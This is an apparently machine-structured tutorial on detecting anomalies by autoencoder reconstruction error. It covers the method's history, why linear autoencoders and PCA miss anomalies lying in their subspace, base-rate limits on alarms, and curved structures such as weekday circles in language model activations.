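# Anomaly detection by autoencoder reconstruction error: manifolds, memorisation and over-generalisation

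## The detector and the assumption behind it

Anomaly detection is the task of finding anomalies, which are inputs that do not come from the process that produced the ordinary ones, such as a fraudulent payment among genuine payments or the vibration of a motor whose bearing has begun to fail. Often nobody has examples of the anomalies they want to find, or the next anomaly may look nothing like the last. One family of methods therefore learns only from ordinary examples, called the benign data, and flags any input that does not fit them.

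An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. To detect anomalies, an engineer trains one on benign data and then scores each new input by its reconstruction error, the squared distance between the input and the network's output. This method assumes that a network trained only on benign inputs will reproduce other inputs badly. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) list network intrusion detection, industrial inspection, medical imaging and video surveillance among the method's uses, but they doubt that the assumption holds.

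### Encoder, code and decoder

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder, g, turns an input x of n numbers into a shorter list of d numbers, the code. The decoder, h, sees only the code and rebuilds all n numbers from it. The anomaly score is then

s(x) = ‖x − h(g(x))‖²

Some authors divide this by n, which leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged.

*An Introduction to Autoencoders* (Michelucci, 2022) gives an example with MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so n = 784. The encoder reduces the 784 grey values to 16 numbers, from which the decoder produces a blurred but nearly always legible digit. With a code of only 8 numbers, the decoder gets some digits wrong, for instance turning a 4 into a 9.

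A code with fewer dimensions than the input is called a bottleneck. Without a bottleneck or some other constraint, the autoencoder could learn the identity function, which returns every input unchanged. The reconstruction error would then be zero for a digit, a shoe or random noise, so it could not be used to detect anomalies.

A code of 16 numbers can represent the 784 pixels of a digit because those pixels are far from independent. Images of a clock face with a single hand are an even simpler case. Each image has hundreds of pixels, but the angle of the hand determines all of them. As the hand turns, the images trace a closed curve through the space of all possible images. The curve is a manifold, which is a smooth, possibly curved surface of few dimensions inside a space of many. It has to bend, since the point halfway along the straight line between two of the images is a picture with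 two faint hands, which the clock never shows. An autoencoder with a small code can in principle learn where an image lies along the curve and redraw the image from that position. If an image lies off the curve, the hope is that the decoder will return a nearby clock image instead, producing a large error.

An autoencoder can also take the activations of another neural network as inputs, instead of pixels. An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer computes from the previous layer's output. In a language model, every layer produces an activation for each token (a word or piece of a word), and each is often thousands of numbers long. The autoencoder learns to copy the activations that arise in benign use, and the formula for the score stays the same.

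### From errors to alarms

The usual procedure runs as follows.

1. Collect benign examples and set some of them aside.
2. Train the autoencoder on the rest by adjusting its parameters until the mean squared reconstruction error over those examples is as small as training can make it.
3. Compute the error of each benign example that was set aside.
4. Choose a quantile of those held-out errors as the threshold, for example the value that 99% of them fall below.
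5. Flag any new input whose error exceeds the threshold.

With 10,000 held-out examples, a threshold at the 99% quantile sits near the hundredth-largest error. If later benign traffic comes from the same process, about 1% of its errors will exceed the threshold. The examples must be held out because a network can fit its training examples more closely than new ones, so a threshold taken from the training errors may be too low.

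None of these steps uses an anomaly. This is the method's appeal, but it also means that the engineer knows roughly how often the detector will raise a false alarm and very little about how often it will catch a real anomaly.

Michelucci tested the idea by adding one picture of a shoe to the 10,000 MNIST test digits. His autoencoder, this time with a code of 64 numbers, had trained only on the 60,000 training digits. The shoe had the largest error, 0.062. The next largest, 0.022, came from a digit that could be a 4 or an unfinished 9. The ranking was perfect here, but a threshold chosen to flag 1% of digits would have flagged about a hundred of them along with the shoe. A shoe is also a very easy anomaly to detect among digits.

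### Where the method came from

Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck (1995), in *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*, built Hippo, a system that learned to reconstruct only the positive examples of a category and classified new cases by how well it reconstructed them. At about the same time, Petsche, Marcantonio and colleagues at Siemens independently developed a similar detector, described in *A Neural Network Autoassociator for Induction Motor Failure Prediction*. They first trained ordinary classifiers to tell healthy electric motors from faulty ones by the spectrum of the current. These classifiers were 92% to 100% accurate on the motor that supplied the training data, but only 25% to 55% accurate on a second motor. A newly installed motor has no fault examples of its own until it breaks, so the team instead trained an autoencoder on each motor's healthy spectra, with 319 or 320 inputs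 and a code of 20 numbers.

Their field system reported a fault only if more than five of the last ten measurements had errors more than five standard deviations above the mean training error, which is a wide margin. When a filter on a water pump clogged, the only failure the system had encountered by the time of writing, the daily average error jumped from less than one standard deviation above that mean to more than twenty.

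Hawkins, He and colleagues brought the idea to data mining in 2002, under the name replicator networks, in *Outlier Detection Using Replicator Neural Networks*. A replicator network is an autoencoder whose middle layer rounds its values to a few fixed levels. Theirs had three units in that layer with four levels each, which allows 64 different codes. In *Anomaly Detection Using Autoencoders with Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, Sakurada and Yairi (2014) compared autoencoders with principal component analysis (PCA), which approximates data by a flat subspace. They used simulated data and spacecraft telemetry, and reported that autoencoders caught subtle anomalies that PCA missed. Their companion paper, *Dimensionality Reduction with the Autoencoder for Anomaly Detection of Spacecrafts* (2014), describes one such test. The autoencoder learned from the first 600 of 965 time steps of 17 readings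 from a Japanese satellite, and its error rose sharply around step 930, close to a known fault near step 960.

### Clean and contaminated training data

The procedure above assumes that the training examples are known to be normal. This setting is called semi-supervised anomaly detection. In the unsupervised setting, the autoencoder trains on a dataset containing an unknown number of anomalies and then scores that same dataset.

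Hawkins and colleagues trained their replicator networks without labels. They started with a public set of nearly five million network connections, 80% of which were attacks. Attacks were too common in this set to count as unusual, so they followed earlier work and kept only the connections with a successful login. This left 703,066 records, of which 0.48% were attacks. They trained one network for each type of service and got the best result on web traffic. That network was trained on a sample of 5,674 records, including 22 attacks. When it ranked all 567,497 web records by reconstruction error, all 2,211 attacks were in the top 1%.

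So a little contamination need not ruin the detector, but Michelucci notes that the method then also requires the anomalies to be so few that they hardly affect what the network learns. He thinks card fraud, at around 0.1% of transactions, would meet this condition. The training objective averages the squared error over every training example, anomalies included, and squaring gives the worst-reconstructed examples the most weight. Training therefore pushes the network to reconstruct the same inputs that the detector needs it to reconstruct badly, and if there are enough of them, or the network is flexible enough, it will learn to do so. Bouman and Heskes cite several groups who observed that autoencoders reconstruct the anomalies in their training data fairly easily.

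Clean data remove this problem. They do not settle whether the network will reconstruct anomalies that it has never processed.

### Two assumptions, one of them trained

The detector works if two things are true:

- The autoencoder reconstructs benign inputs well, including new ones.
- The autoencoder reconstructs anomalies badly.

These claims are separate and have quite different support, though people tend to combine them into the single claim that benign inputs will have lower errors than anomalies.

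Training works directly on the claim about benign inputs. The quantity it minimises is

(1/N) Σ ‖xᵢ − h(g(xᵢ))‖²

where x₁ to x_N are the training examples, all of them benign if the data are clean. Whether the success carries over to new benign inputs is something that the held-out examples can check. If their errors are much larger than the training errors, the engineer will notice, and can collect more data or change the network.

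The formula does not refer to anomalies. Two autoencoders with the same error on every benign example have the same training loss, even if they behave in opposite ways on other inputs. The identity function is the extreme case, since it reconstructs benign inputs perfectly but does the same for anomalies, and so cannot detect them. A bottleneck helps somewhat by preventing the network from copying every possible input perfectly. However, it does not determine which inputs the network copies badly, and a decoder can often produce outputs well outside the benign data.

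Early users knew they were relying on an inference. Japkowicz stated it in 2001, in *Supervised Versus Unsupervised Binary-Learning by Feedforward Neural Networks*, as the rule that a new instance must be positive if the network generalises to it and negative if it does not. In the satellite paper, Sakurada and Yairi explain that anomalous data have large errors because the network has not learned them. But neural networks are useful because they do passably on inputs they have not learned. A digit detector, for example, has to reconstruct sevens in handwriting that was not in its training data. The inference holds only if this ability stops at the edge of the benign data, and nothing in training makes it stop there.

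Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, make the same criticism by comparing autoencoders with normalised probability models. A normalised model's total probability is fixed, so raising the probability of the training data lowers it elsewhere. An autoencoder has no such constraint and can reduce its error on digits without increasing its error on anything else. Their autoencoder, trained on MNIST, also reconstructed blank images, characters from other alphabets and fragments of digits. It failed to reconstruct a picture of a shirt, so it had not simply become the identity function, but a test using only images of clothing would have missed the problem.

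### Measuring a detector, and the cost of false alarms

Once there are anomalies to test with, a threshold can be judged by its detection rate, the share of anomalies the detector flags, and its false positive rate, the share of benign inputs it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. Petsche and colleagues showed this for their motors by plotting false alarms and missed faults against the threshold. As the threshold rose, false alarms fell and missed faults increased.

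To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false positive rate over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random benign input. A value of 1 means that every anomaly scores higher than every benign input, and 0.5 is the value expected from random scoring.

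A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. If it scores every anomaly above 99% of benign inputs and below the remaining 1%, its AUROC is 0.99, but it catches no anomalies at any threshold with a false positive rate under 1%.

Whether 1% is a tolerable rate depends on how rare anomalies are. Suppose a service receives one million requests, 100 of which are attacks, and its detector has an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate:

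| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 80 |
| Benign | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,079 |

Of the 10,079 alarms, 80 are real, so the precision (the share of alarms that point to an actual attack) is 0.8%. Catching all 100 attacks would raise it only to 1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 7%, and the false positive rate would have to drop to roughly 8 in 100,000 for half of the alarms to be real.

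Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), considered a similar case, a small computer installation with a million log records a day, 20 of which are traces of intrusions. Even if a detector flags all 20, a third of its alarms are false at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, and about 98% are false at 1 in 1,000. He also cited studies of operators in power stations and other plants, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

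To set the threshold at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, an engineer needs at least several hundred thousand held-out benign examples, because with fewer, a few odd inputs determine where the threshold falls. The motor monitor avoided this problem by waiting for six bad measurements out of ten. That works for a fault that persists, but not for a single malicious request, which can be measured only once.

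## Reconstruction error when the model is linear

An autoencoder is linear if its encoder and decoder only multiply by fixed weights and add constants. There is little practical reason to train one, since PCA gives the same answer directly. But the linear case is worth studying because simple algebra shows exactly which inputs the detector reproduces well, including inputs far from the benign data.

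### PCA as a detector

PCA starts from m benign examples of n numbers each. Subtract the benign mean μ from every example and stack the results as the rows of a matrix X. The singular value decomposition factorises this matrix as

X = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V, v₁ to v_n, are mutually perpendicular unit vectors in the input space. The diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how widely the data spread along each vector's direction. The variance along v_j is λ_j = σ_j²/m. PCA keeps the d directions with the largest variances, v₁ to v_d.

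Every input x has a coordinate t_j = v_jᵀ(x − μ) along each direction. The first d coordinates are the code, and the decoder returns μ + t₁v₁ + … + t_d v_d. Because the directions are at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives the reconstruction error as the sum of the squared coordinates that PCA dropped:

s(x) = t²_{d+1} + … + t²_n

The reconstruction error is the squared distance from x to a flat d-dimensional subspace through the benign mean. No other subspace of that dimension gives a smaller total error on the benign examples. Their average error is the sum of the variances along the dropped directions, λ_{d+1} + … + λ_n.

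Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity, so that benign pairs of readings lie close to the diagonal. Let the mean be (0, 0), the variance along the diagonal 4 and the variance across it 0.01. Most benign pairs then lie between about (−3, −3) and (3, 3). With a code of one number, PCA keeps only the diagonal direction, so it replaces both readings with their average. The pair (1, −1) becomes (0, 0), and its error is 1² + 1² = 2. This is 200 times the average benign error of 0.01, so the disagreement is easy to detect.

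### Why a linear autoencoder gives the same scores

Let B be the encoder's weights and A the decoder's, and assume again that the data have mean zero. The network's output is ABx. Since the code has only d numbers, all the outputs lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions. Training searches for the product AB with the smallest squared error, which PCA already provides.

Bourlard and Kamp (1988), in *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition*, derived the optimal weights from a singular value decomposition, without any training. They also showed that if the code layer is the only hidden layer and the output is linear, nonlinear units in the code layer do not reduce the training error, because the decoder still combines the code linearly and its outputs lie in a flat subspace. They checked this on 60 speech vectors of 16 numbers each, with a code of five numbers.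 Further training from the decomposition's weights could not lower the error, and training from random weights always got stuck at a higher error.

Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that when every unit is linear, the training error has a single minimum, apart from changes of coordinates within the code. At that minimum, AB projects each input perpendicularly onto the PCA subspace. Every other point where the gradient vanishes is a saddle, from which some change of weights still lowers the error. In the sensor example, one saddle keeps the direction across the diagonal instead of along it. A network stuck there would reproduce (1, −1) perfectly and have an average benign error of 4. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, extended part of this result to linear networks of any depth and width, proving that every local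 minimum is global. Deeper networks can, however, have saddles where no direction has negative curvature.

Baldi and Hornik also studied what such a network does with inputs it has never received, which is what matters for anomaly detection. They found that the distortion is exactly the input's distance to the PCA subspace. A linear autoencoder at its optimum therefore gives every input the same score as PCA with the same code dimension.

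This requires the benign data to vary at least slightly in every direction. Suppose the sensor readings lay exactly on the diagonal. An encoder could then copy the first reading and ignore the second, and every benign error would be zero. But the network would rebuild (1, −1) as (1, 1), with an error of 4 instead of 2. Measurement noise usually removes this ambiguity, except when there are fewer examples than input dimensions.

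The codes can differ even when the scores agree. If the encoder doubles every code and the decoder halves it, the output does not change, and the same holds for any invertible mixing of the code's coordinates that the decoder reverses. Plaut (2018), in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, notes that the trained weights span the PCA subspace but are not the principal directions, and shows how to recover those directions from the weights.

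### Zero error at any distance

PCA replaces both readings in a sensor pair with their average, so it returns (100, 100) unchanged and the error is 0. By this score, the pair is at least as normal as every benign example, though hardly any benign reading exceeds 6. An anomaly near the diagonal can also go undetected. The pair (100, 100.1) has an error of 0.005, half the benign average.

Bouman and Heskes build on Bourlard and Kamp to prove that this happens in any number of dimensions. Let V_d be the matrix of the d directions that PCA keeps, with all inputs measured from the benign mean.

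1. Choose any point a in the subspace. It has the form a = V_d c for some list c of d numbers.
2. Its reconstruction is V_dV_dᵀa = V_d(V_dᵀV_d)c. The kept directions are at right angles and have length 1, so V_dᵀV_d is the identity matrix. The reconstruction is therefore V_d c = a, and the error is zero.
3. To get far from the data, project all the benign examples onto the subspace and start from one on the outer boundary of the projected cloud. Move a distance L straight outwards, staying in the subspace. The new point is at least L away from every benign example, and its error is still zero.

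L can be arbitrarily large, so the distance from the benign data can be too. The proof carries over to linear autoencoders because the decoder undoes any mixing of the code's coordinates by the encoder. It also holds when the two layers have bias terms, because at the optimum these have the same effect as subtracting the mean, and so only make the subspace pass through the mean.

This problem occurs even when the training set contains no anomalies. Collecting more benign examples does not help, because it only makes the estimate of the subspace more accurate.

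How much the blind spot matters depends on the anomalies. On average, a fraction d/n of the squared length of a displacement in a random direction lies inside the subspace. For a code of 16 numbers and images of 784 pixels, that is about 2%, so nearly all of a random displacement shows up in the error. Real anomalies are often less random. If both sensors read 100 because a machine is overheating, the readings still agree, and the residual doesn't reveal the problem. Bouman and Heskes add that an attacker could deliberately look for such regions. Nonlinear autoencoders can also have low errors far from their training data, though the shape of those regions is harder to work out.

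### Adding a distance inside the subspace

The information that the residual misses is still in the code. For (100, 100) the coordinate along the diagonal is about 141, whereas the benign standard deviation in that direction is 2. Hotelling's T-squared measures how unusual the code is by dividing each squared coordinate by its benign variance:

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + … + t_d²/λ_d

Engineers who monitor industrial processes commonly use T² alongside the squared residual, called the Q statistic or squared prediction error. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) describes T² as monitoring variation within known operating bounds and Q as an indicator of events that break the modelled correlations. For example, T² would rise if a machine overheated while its sensors still agreed, and Q would rise if one sensor drifted away from its partner.

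The Mahalanobis distance covers both kinds of departure. It is the distance from the benign mean, with each direction scaled by the benign spread along it. Its square is

M² = t₁²/λ₁ + … + t_n²/λ_n

or equivalently (x − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(x − μ), where S is the covariance matrix of the benign data. The sum runs over all n directions, so M² equals T² plus a version of the residual in which each dropped coordinate is divided by its own variance. In the sensor example there is only one dropped direction, with variance 0.01, so M² = T² + Q/0.01.

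| Input | Q | T² | M² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), an ordinary benign pair | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 200 |
| (100, 100) | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Threshold for 1% false alarms | 0.066 | 6.6 | 9.2 |

The thresholds assume that the benign data follow a normal distribution. Q catches only (1, −1), T² catches only (100, 100), and M² catches both. An alarm that goes off when either Q or T² exceeds its threshold also catches both, but with two tests at 1% each, the false positive rate rises to about 2%. Engineers can also merge the two statistics into one number, such as the combined index described in *Unsupervised High Impedance Fault Detection Using Autoencoder and Principal Component Analysis* (2023).

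Mahalanobis distance has problems of its own. Dividing by a very small variance magnifies any error in estimating that variance, and with fewer examples than dimensions some estimated variances are zero, so the formula divides by zero. The sum can also hide a departure in one direction among ordinary variation in all the others. With 1,000 dimensions and normally distributed data, M² averages 1,000 and the 1% threshold is about 1,107. A departure of five standard deviations along one direction adds only about 25 to the M² of an otherwise ordinary input, which will usually leave it below the threshold.

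The codes of a linear autoencoder give the same T² as PCA if the calculation uses the codes' covariance matrix, because any mixing of the coordinates then cancels. The Euclidean length of the code is not a safe substitute, because it depends on the mixing that training happened to produce.

Contamination can damage both statistics, since outliers in the training data can tilt the subspace towards themselves. Hubert, Rousseeuw and Vanden Branden (2005), in *ROBPCA*, use a version of PCA that limits the influence of outliers, and plot each example by its distance within the subspace and its distance from the subspace. They call a point like (100, 100) a "good leverage point" because it agrees with the fitted subspace, although an anomaly detector should flag it. One of their datasets contains spectra of 39 gasoline samples, six of them with added alcohol. Ordinary PCA flagged only one of the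 six, and only narrowly, because its first direction had turned towards them. The robust version clearly separated all six.

Mahalanobis distance catches both example points, but on data with many dimensions it can do worse than the PCA residual. In *Quantum-Inspired Tensor Network Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection*, Gurkanli and Spannowsky (2026) compared several detectors on simulated jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. They fitted each detector to ordinary jets, described by 144 numbers each, and tested it on jets from decaying top quarks. They added 0.001 to every variance to keep the smallest ones from dominating the Mahalanobis score, but its AUROC was still only 0.67. The PCA residual reached 0.72 with a code of 8 numbers, 0.75 with 16 and 0.78 with 32. This is one dataset with one kind of anomaly, so it does not establish a general ranking. Mahalanobis distance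 treats the benign data as a single ellipsoid, and Gurkanli and Spannowsky expect it to do poorly when the data are curved, form several clusters or are otherwise far from normally distributed.

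## Curved data and what PCA misses

PCA and Mahalanobis distance both describe the benign data by a mean and a set of straight directions. This works badly for data that curve back on themselves, and the simplest case is a circle. Suppose every benign input is a point (cos θ, sin θ) on the unit circle, with all angles θ equally likely. The angle alone determines each benign point, just as the angle of the hand determined each picture of the clock. Any point off the circle is an anomaly.

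### Scoring the centre of a circle

The benign mean is the origin, the centre of the circle, and the variance is 0.5 in every direction. PCA with two components keeps the whole plane, so it returns every input unchanged and every error is zero. The centre therefore gets the same score as the benign points, although it lies at distance 1 from all of them.

Dropping a component makes detection worse. All directions have the same variance, so the choice of which to keep is arbitrary. If PCA keeps the horizontal one, the error of a benign point at angle θ is sin²θ, which averages 0.5 and reaches 1 at the top of the circle. The centre still has an error of 0, so the detector now ranks it as more normal than almost every benign point.

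Mahalanobis distance caught (100, 100) in the sensor example, but it cannot help here. If r is an input's distance from the centre, then M² = 2r². Every benign point has an M² of 2, and the centre has 0, the lowest possible value. Flagging unusually low values as well would catch the centre, but only because every point on this circle is the same distance from the mean. It would not work for a crescent or a spiral.

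An ideal detector would replace each input with the nearest point on the circle. For an input at distance r > 0 from the centre, that is the point at radius 1 in the same direction, so the error is (r − 1)². At the centre, every point on the circle is equally near, so the error is 1 for any of them.

| Input | PCA, one component | PCA, two components | M² | Nearest point on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
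| (1, 0), benign | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 1), benign | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 0), the centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1.1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2.42 | 0.01 |
| (5, 0) | 0 | 0 | 50 | 16 |

Whether an error of 0.01 should raise an alarm depends on the noise. If the benign radii scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the mean benign error is 0.0004 and a point at radius 1.1 is easy to detect. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the same point is ordinary.

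### Why one number cannot encode a closed loop

An autoencoder with a code of one number can't solve this problem exactly by computing the angle in the encoder and drawing the point at that angle in the decoder. The usual network layers compute continuous functions, so their output never jumps when the input moves slightly. But the angle jumps from 360° back to 0° after a full turn.

No other choice of code avoids the difficulty, as a short argument proves.

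1. Let g(θ) be the code of the benign point at angle θ, and let D(θ) = g(θ) − g(θ + 180°) be the difference between the codes of two opposite points.
2. Half a turn further on, the two points have swapped places, so D(θ + 180°) = −D(θ).
3. D is continuous, and it either changes sign over that half turn or is zero at both ends. Either way it is zero at some angle, where two opposite points have the same code.
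4. The decoder returns one output for both points. They are a distance 2 apart, so the output is at least 1 away from one of them.

Some benign point therefore has a squared error of at least 1, as large as the ideal error of the centre. The clock images also form a closed loop, so a one-number code must assign the same value to two different images.

The average training error can hide this defect. A network's code can follow the angle around most of the circle, then return quickly to its starting value over one short arc. Within that arc, the code passes through the values used for the rest of the circle, so the decoder returns points from all around it and the squared error averages 2. If the arc contains 1.5% of the benign points, the overall average error is only 0.03. But two thirds of the points in the arc, or 1% of all benign points, have errors above 1. A threshold at the 99% quantile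 would then be about 1, so the detector could narrowly miss the centre.

An open curve doesn't have this problem, because its two ends can have different codes. One of Bouman and Heskes's test datasets had points scattered around the parabola y = x², which they encoded with one number. So that the autoencoder could follow the bend, they replaced the single hidden layer of 5 units on each side of the code with two layers, of 100 and 20 units.

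For the circle, a second code dimension removes the conflict, since the encoder can pass on both coordinates. But two numbers can also describe points off the circle, and the training loss does not penalise a network for reproducing them.

A trained autoencoder's learned range is the set of all outputs it can produce. Ideally this would be only the circle, but continuity also rules that out. By a standard result in topology, a continuous map of the plane that fixes every point of the circle must also output every point inside it. The learned range of any network that reproduces the circle perfectly therefore includes the centre. The network may still reproduce the centre inaccurately, because the input that produces the centre may be a different point.

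### Kernel PCA

Kernel PCA is another way to handle curved data. It computes fixed nonlinear features of each input and applies ordinary PCA to them. For the circle, the features can be x², √2·xy and y². Every benign point satisfies x² + y² = 1, so the benign data lie on a plane in feature space, which two components capture exactly. The residual in feature space is (r² − 1)²/2, which is 0 on the circle, 0.5 at the centre and about 0.022 at radius 1.1. The continuity limit does not apply because kernel PCA never has to rebuild the input from a code.

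Kernel PCA uses a kernel, a function that gives the inner product of two feature vectors without computing the vectors themselves, so it can work with very long or even infinite lists of features. However, the user has to choose the kernel in advance, and a poor choice may leave the data as curved as before. The standard version also compares each new input with every training example, which is slow for large datasets. An autoencoder learns its features from the data and needs only one pass through the network to score an input, though its training may settle on a poor solution.

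### Several benign groups: meet, union and join

Benign data may also form several groups, each of them nearly flat. A machine with three sensors might have one operating mode in which only the first reading varies and another in which only the second does, while the third stays at zero in both. The groups then lie along two perpendicular lines through the origin. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, analyse such data with three sets built from the groups' subspaces:

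- The meet contains the points common to all the subspaces. For the machine, this is only the origin.
- The union contains every point that lies in at least one subspace. Here it is a cross made of two lines.
- The join is the smallest flat subspace that contains them all. Here it is the whole plane of the first two readings.

The reading (3, 4, 0) belongs to neither operating mode. It is at distance 0 from the join, 3 from the union and 5 from the meet. The distances always come in this order:

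dist(x, join) ≤ dist(x, union) ≤ dist(x, meet)

Adding points to a set can never increase the distance to it. The join contains the union, and the union contains the meet, so any point is at least as close to the join as to the union, and at least as close to the union as to the meet. The distance to the union is the distance to the nearest group.

A linear autoencoder that preserves the union must also preserve the whole join. If it returns (3, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0) unchanged, then by linearity it also returns their sum, (3, 4, 0), unchanged. The same is true throughout the join, because every point in it is a sum of points from the groups. Similarly, a linear map that reproduces the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the circle must reproduce the entire plane. Yamaç and colleagues call this failure join blindness. If all the anomalies lie in the join, they have zero error, as the benign data do,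 and the AUROC is 0.5.

They also prove that no other learned range containing all the benign data keeps any anomaly further away than the union does. A nonlinear network can have exactly this range. For the machine, one suitable rule takes the first two readings, moves the one with the larger absolute value towards zero by the absolute value of the smaller, and sets every other reading to zero. A few ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) can compute this rule. It leaves every point on the cross unchanged and maps all other points onto the cross.

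The rule turns (3, 4, 0) into (0, 1, 0), with an error of 18, whereas the squared distance to the cross is 9. In general, the reconstruction error is at least the squared distance to the learned range, and equals it only when the network outputs the nearest point in that range. Yamaç and colleagues assume that it does when they move from distances to anomaly scores, and they acknowledge that an ordinary autoencoder need not. Their subspaces are also local approximations to curved surfaces, so the inequality describes a small region of the data rather than its overall shape.

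The opposite failure occurs when the code is too small to hold what distinguishes the groups. Suppose ten equally common groups share one direction with a variance of 1, and each also has its own direction with a variance of 4, with all eleven directions perpendicular. Only a tenth of the data vary along any one group's own direction, so the variance along it is 0.4 over the whole dataset. PCA with one component therefore keeps the shared direction. It discards four fifths of the variance within every group, and the average benign error is 4. Yamaç and colleagues call this meet preference, because the learned range shrinks towards what the groups have in common. Ordinary benign variation then produces large errors, so the threshold has to rise.

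### Circles and curves inside language models

Some language model activations have a curved structure. Engels, Michaud and colleagues searched for it in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They used sparse autoencoders, whose codes are usually longer than their inputs but mostly zeros. They grouped similar decoder directions and looked at the part of the activations that each group reconstructed. In both models, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in one group's reconstructions, and the months did the same in another's.

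Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. In these two models, they replaced an activation's position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this moved the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 questions correctly, so a model can have the circle without being able to do the task.

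Seven points can lie on a circle with no data between them. Engels and colleagues noticed that the days sit at the corners of a heptagon, though phrases like "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) examined these shifts more closely in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly using Llama 3.1 8B. Stating a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Pushing the activation halfway towards the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. The weekdays therefore look more like seven benign groups than a continuous ring, and an autoencoder that learned a smooth ring through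 them would also reproduce points in the empty stretches between the days. However, weekdays are a discrete concept, and Gupta and colleagues did not test continuous ones such as colour.

In Gupta and colleagues' measurements on 32,799 excerpts of ordinary web text, activations for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius. An activation at the centre would be only about one and a half times that far from the nearest day, so it would hardly be unusual within this plane. Most of the spread came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. Once they subtracted this common shift, the spread fell to 0.23 times the radius and the seven clusters separated clearly. To recognise the centre as an anomaly, an autoencoder would have to learn how the context moves the circle. Not every point inside the circle is abnormal, however, because sentences that were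 ambiguous between two days produced activations closer to the centre.

A quantity with many more values can have a more complicated curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters the current line contains. The researchers averaged the model's second-layer activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages trace a twisting curve. Six principal components capture 95% of the variance of these averages, although a single number, the character count, determines the position along the curve.

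Gurnee and colleagues explain the twisting as a compromise. Placing 150 distinguishable counts along a straight line would require some very long activation vectors. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would allow vectors of equal length, but would use up a lot of the available space. A curve in a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable while avoiding both problems. For anomaly detection, the curve poses the same problem as the circle, but in more dimensions. PCA with six components keeps nearly the whole curve, but it also gives zero error to every point in the six-dimensional subspace, however far from the curve.

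### Estimates of intrinsic dimension

These studies each looked for a known concept, whereas estimates of intrinsic dimension are meant to describe a whole set of activations. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways the data can vary locally, so the circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 even though PCA needs two components to reproduce it.

TwoNN, a common estimator of intrinsic dimension, uses each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In many dimensions, volume grows so fast with distance that the second neighbour is usually only slightly further away than the first. If the data are locally uniform in k dimensions, the logarithm of the ratio of the two distances averages 1/k, so an average of 1 indicates a curve and 0.1 indicates ten dimensions. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the estimated dimension rises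 from the first layer to a peak in the middle layers in all six models it covers.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that this pattern cannot reflect the true dimension. They prove that a map that stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, as almost all network layers do, cannot increase the intrinsic dimension. Yet when they applied a common estimator to three language models, the estimates rose in the early layers. They also found that the usual estimators fall further below the true value as that value grows, so a low estimate is weak evidence of a low dimension. Their proof concerns the limit of very small distances, whereas the estimators use distances between actual samples. The estimates may still measure something real about the data at that scale, but they are a poor guide to how many numbers a code needs.

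Estimates of intrinsic dimension also depend on how the data are sampled. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B. Nouns appeared to have the higher intrinsic dimension when the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. With 25 words of each kind and 400 examples per word, prepositions had the higher estimate.

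Activations for the same word form a cluster. An estimator that uses only close neighbours stays inside one word's cluster and measures how context changes that word's activations. If it uses more neighbours than there are examples per word, it has to include other words, and it begins to measure how the clusters are spread out. With 10,000 examples in total, this change begins at 625 different words for a neighbourhood of 16 points and at about 20 words for a neighbourhood of 512. Osman and colleagues found the change where they predicted in all eight models they tested. In the early and middle layers, nearly all of a point's closest neighbours were examples of the same word. This suggests that, at least in those layers, the data a detector has to model is a union of many small groups rather than one smooth surface.

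### Where a flat description is enough

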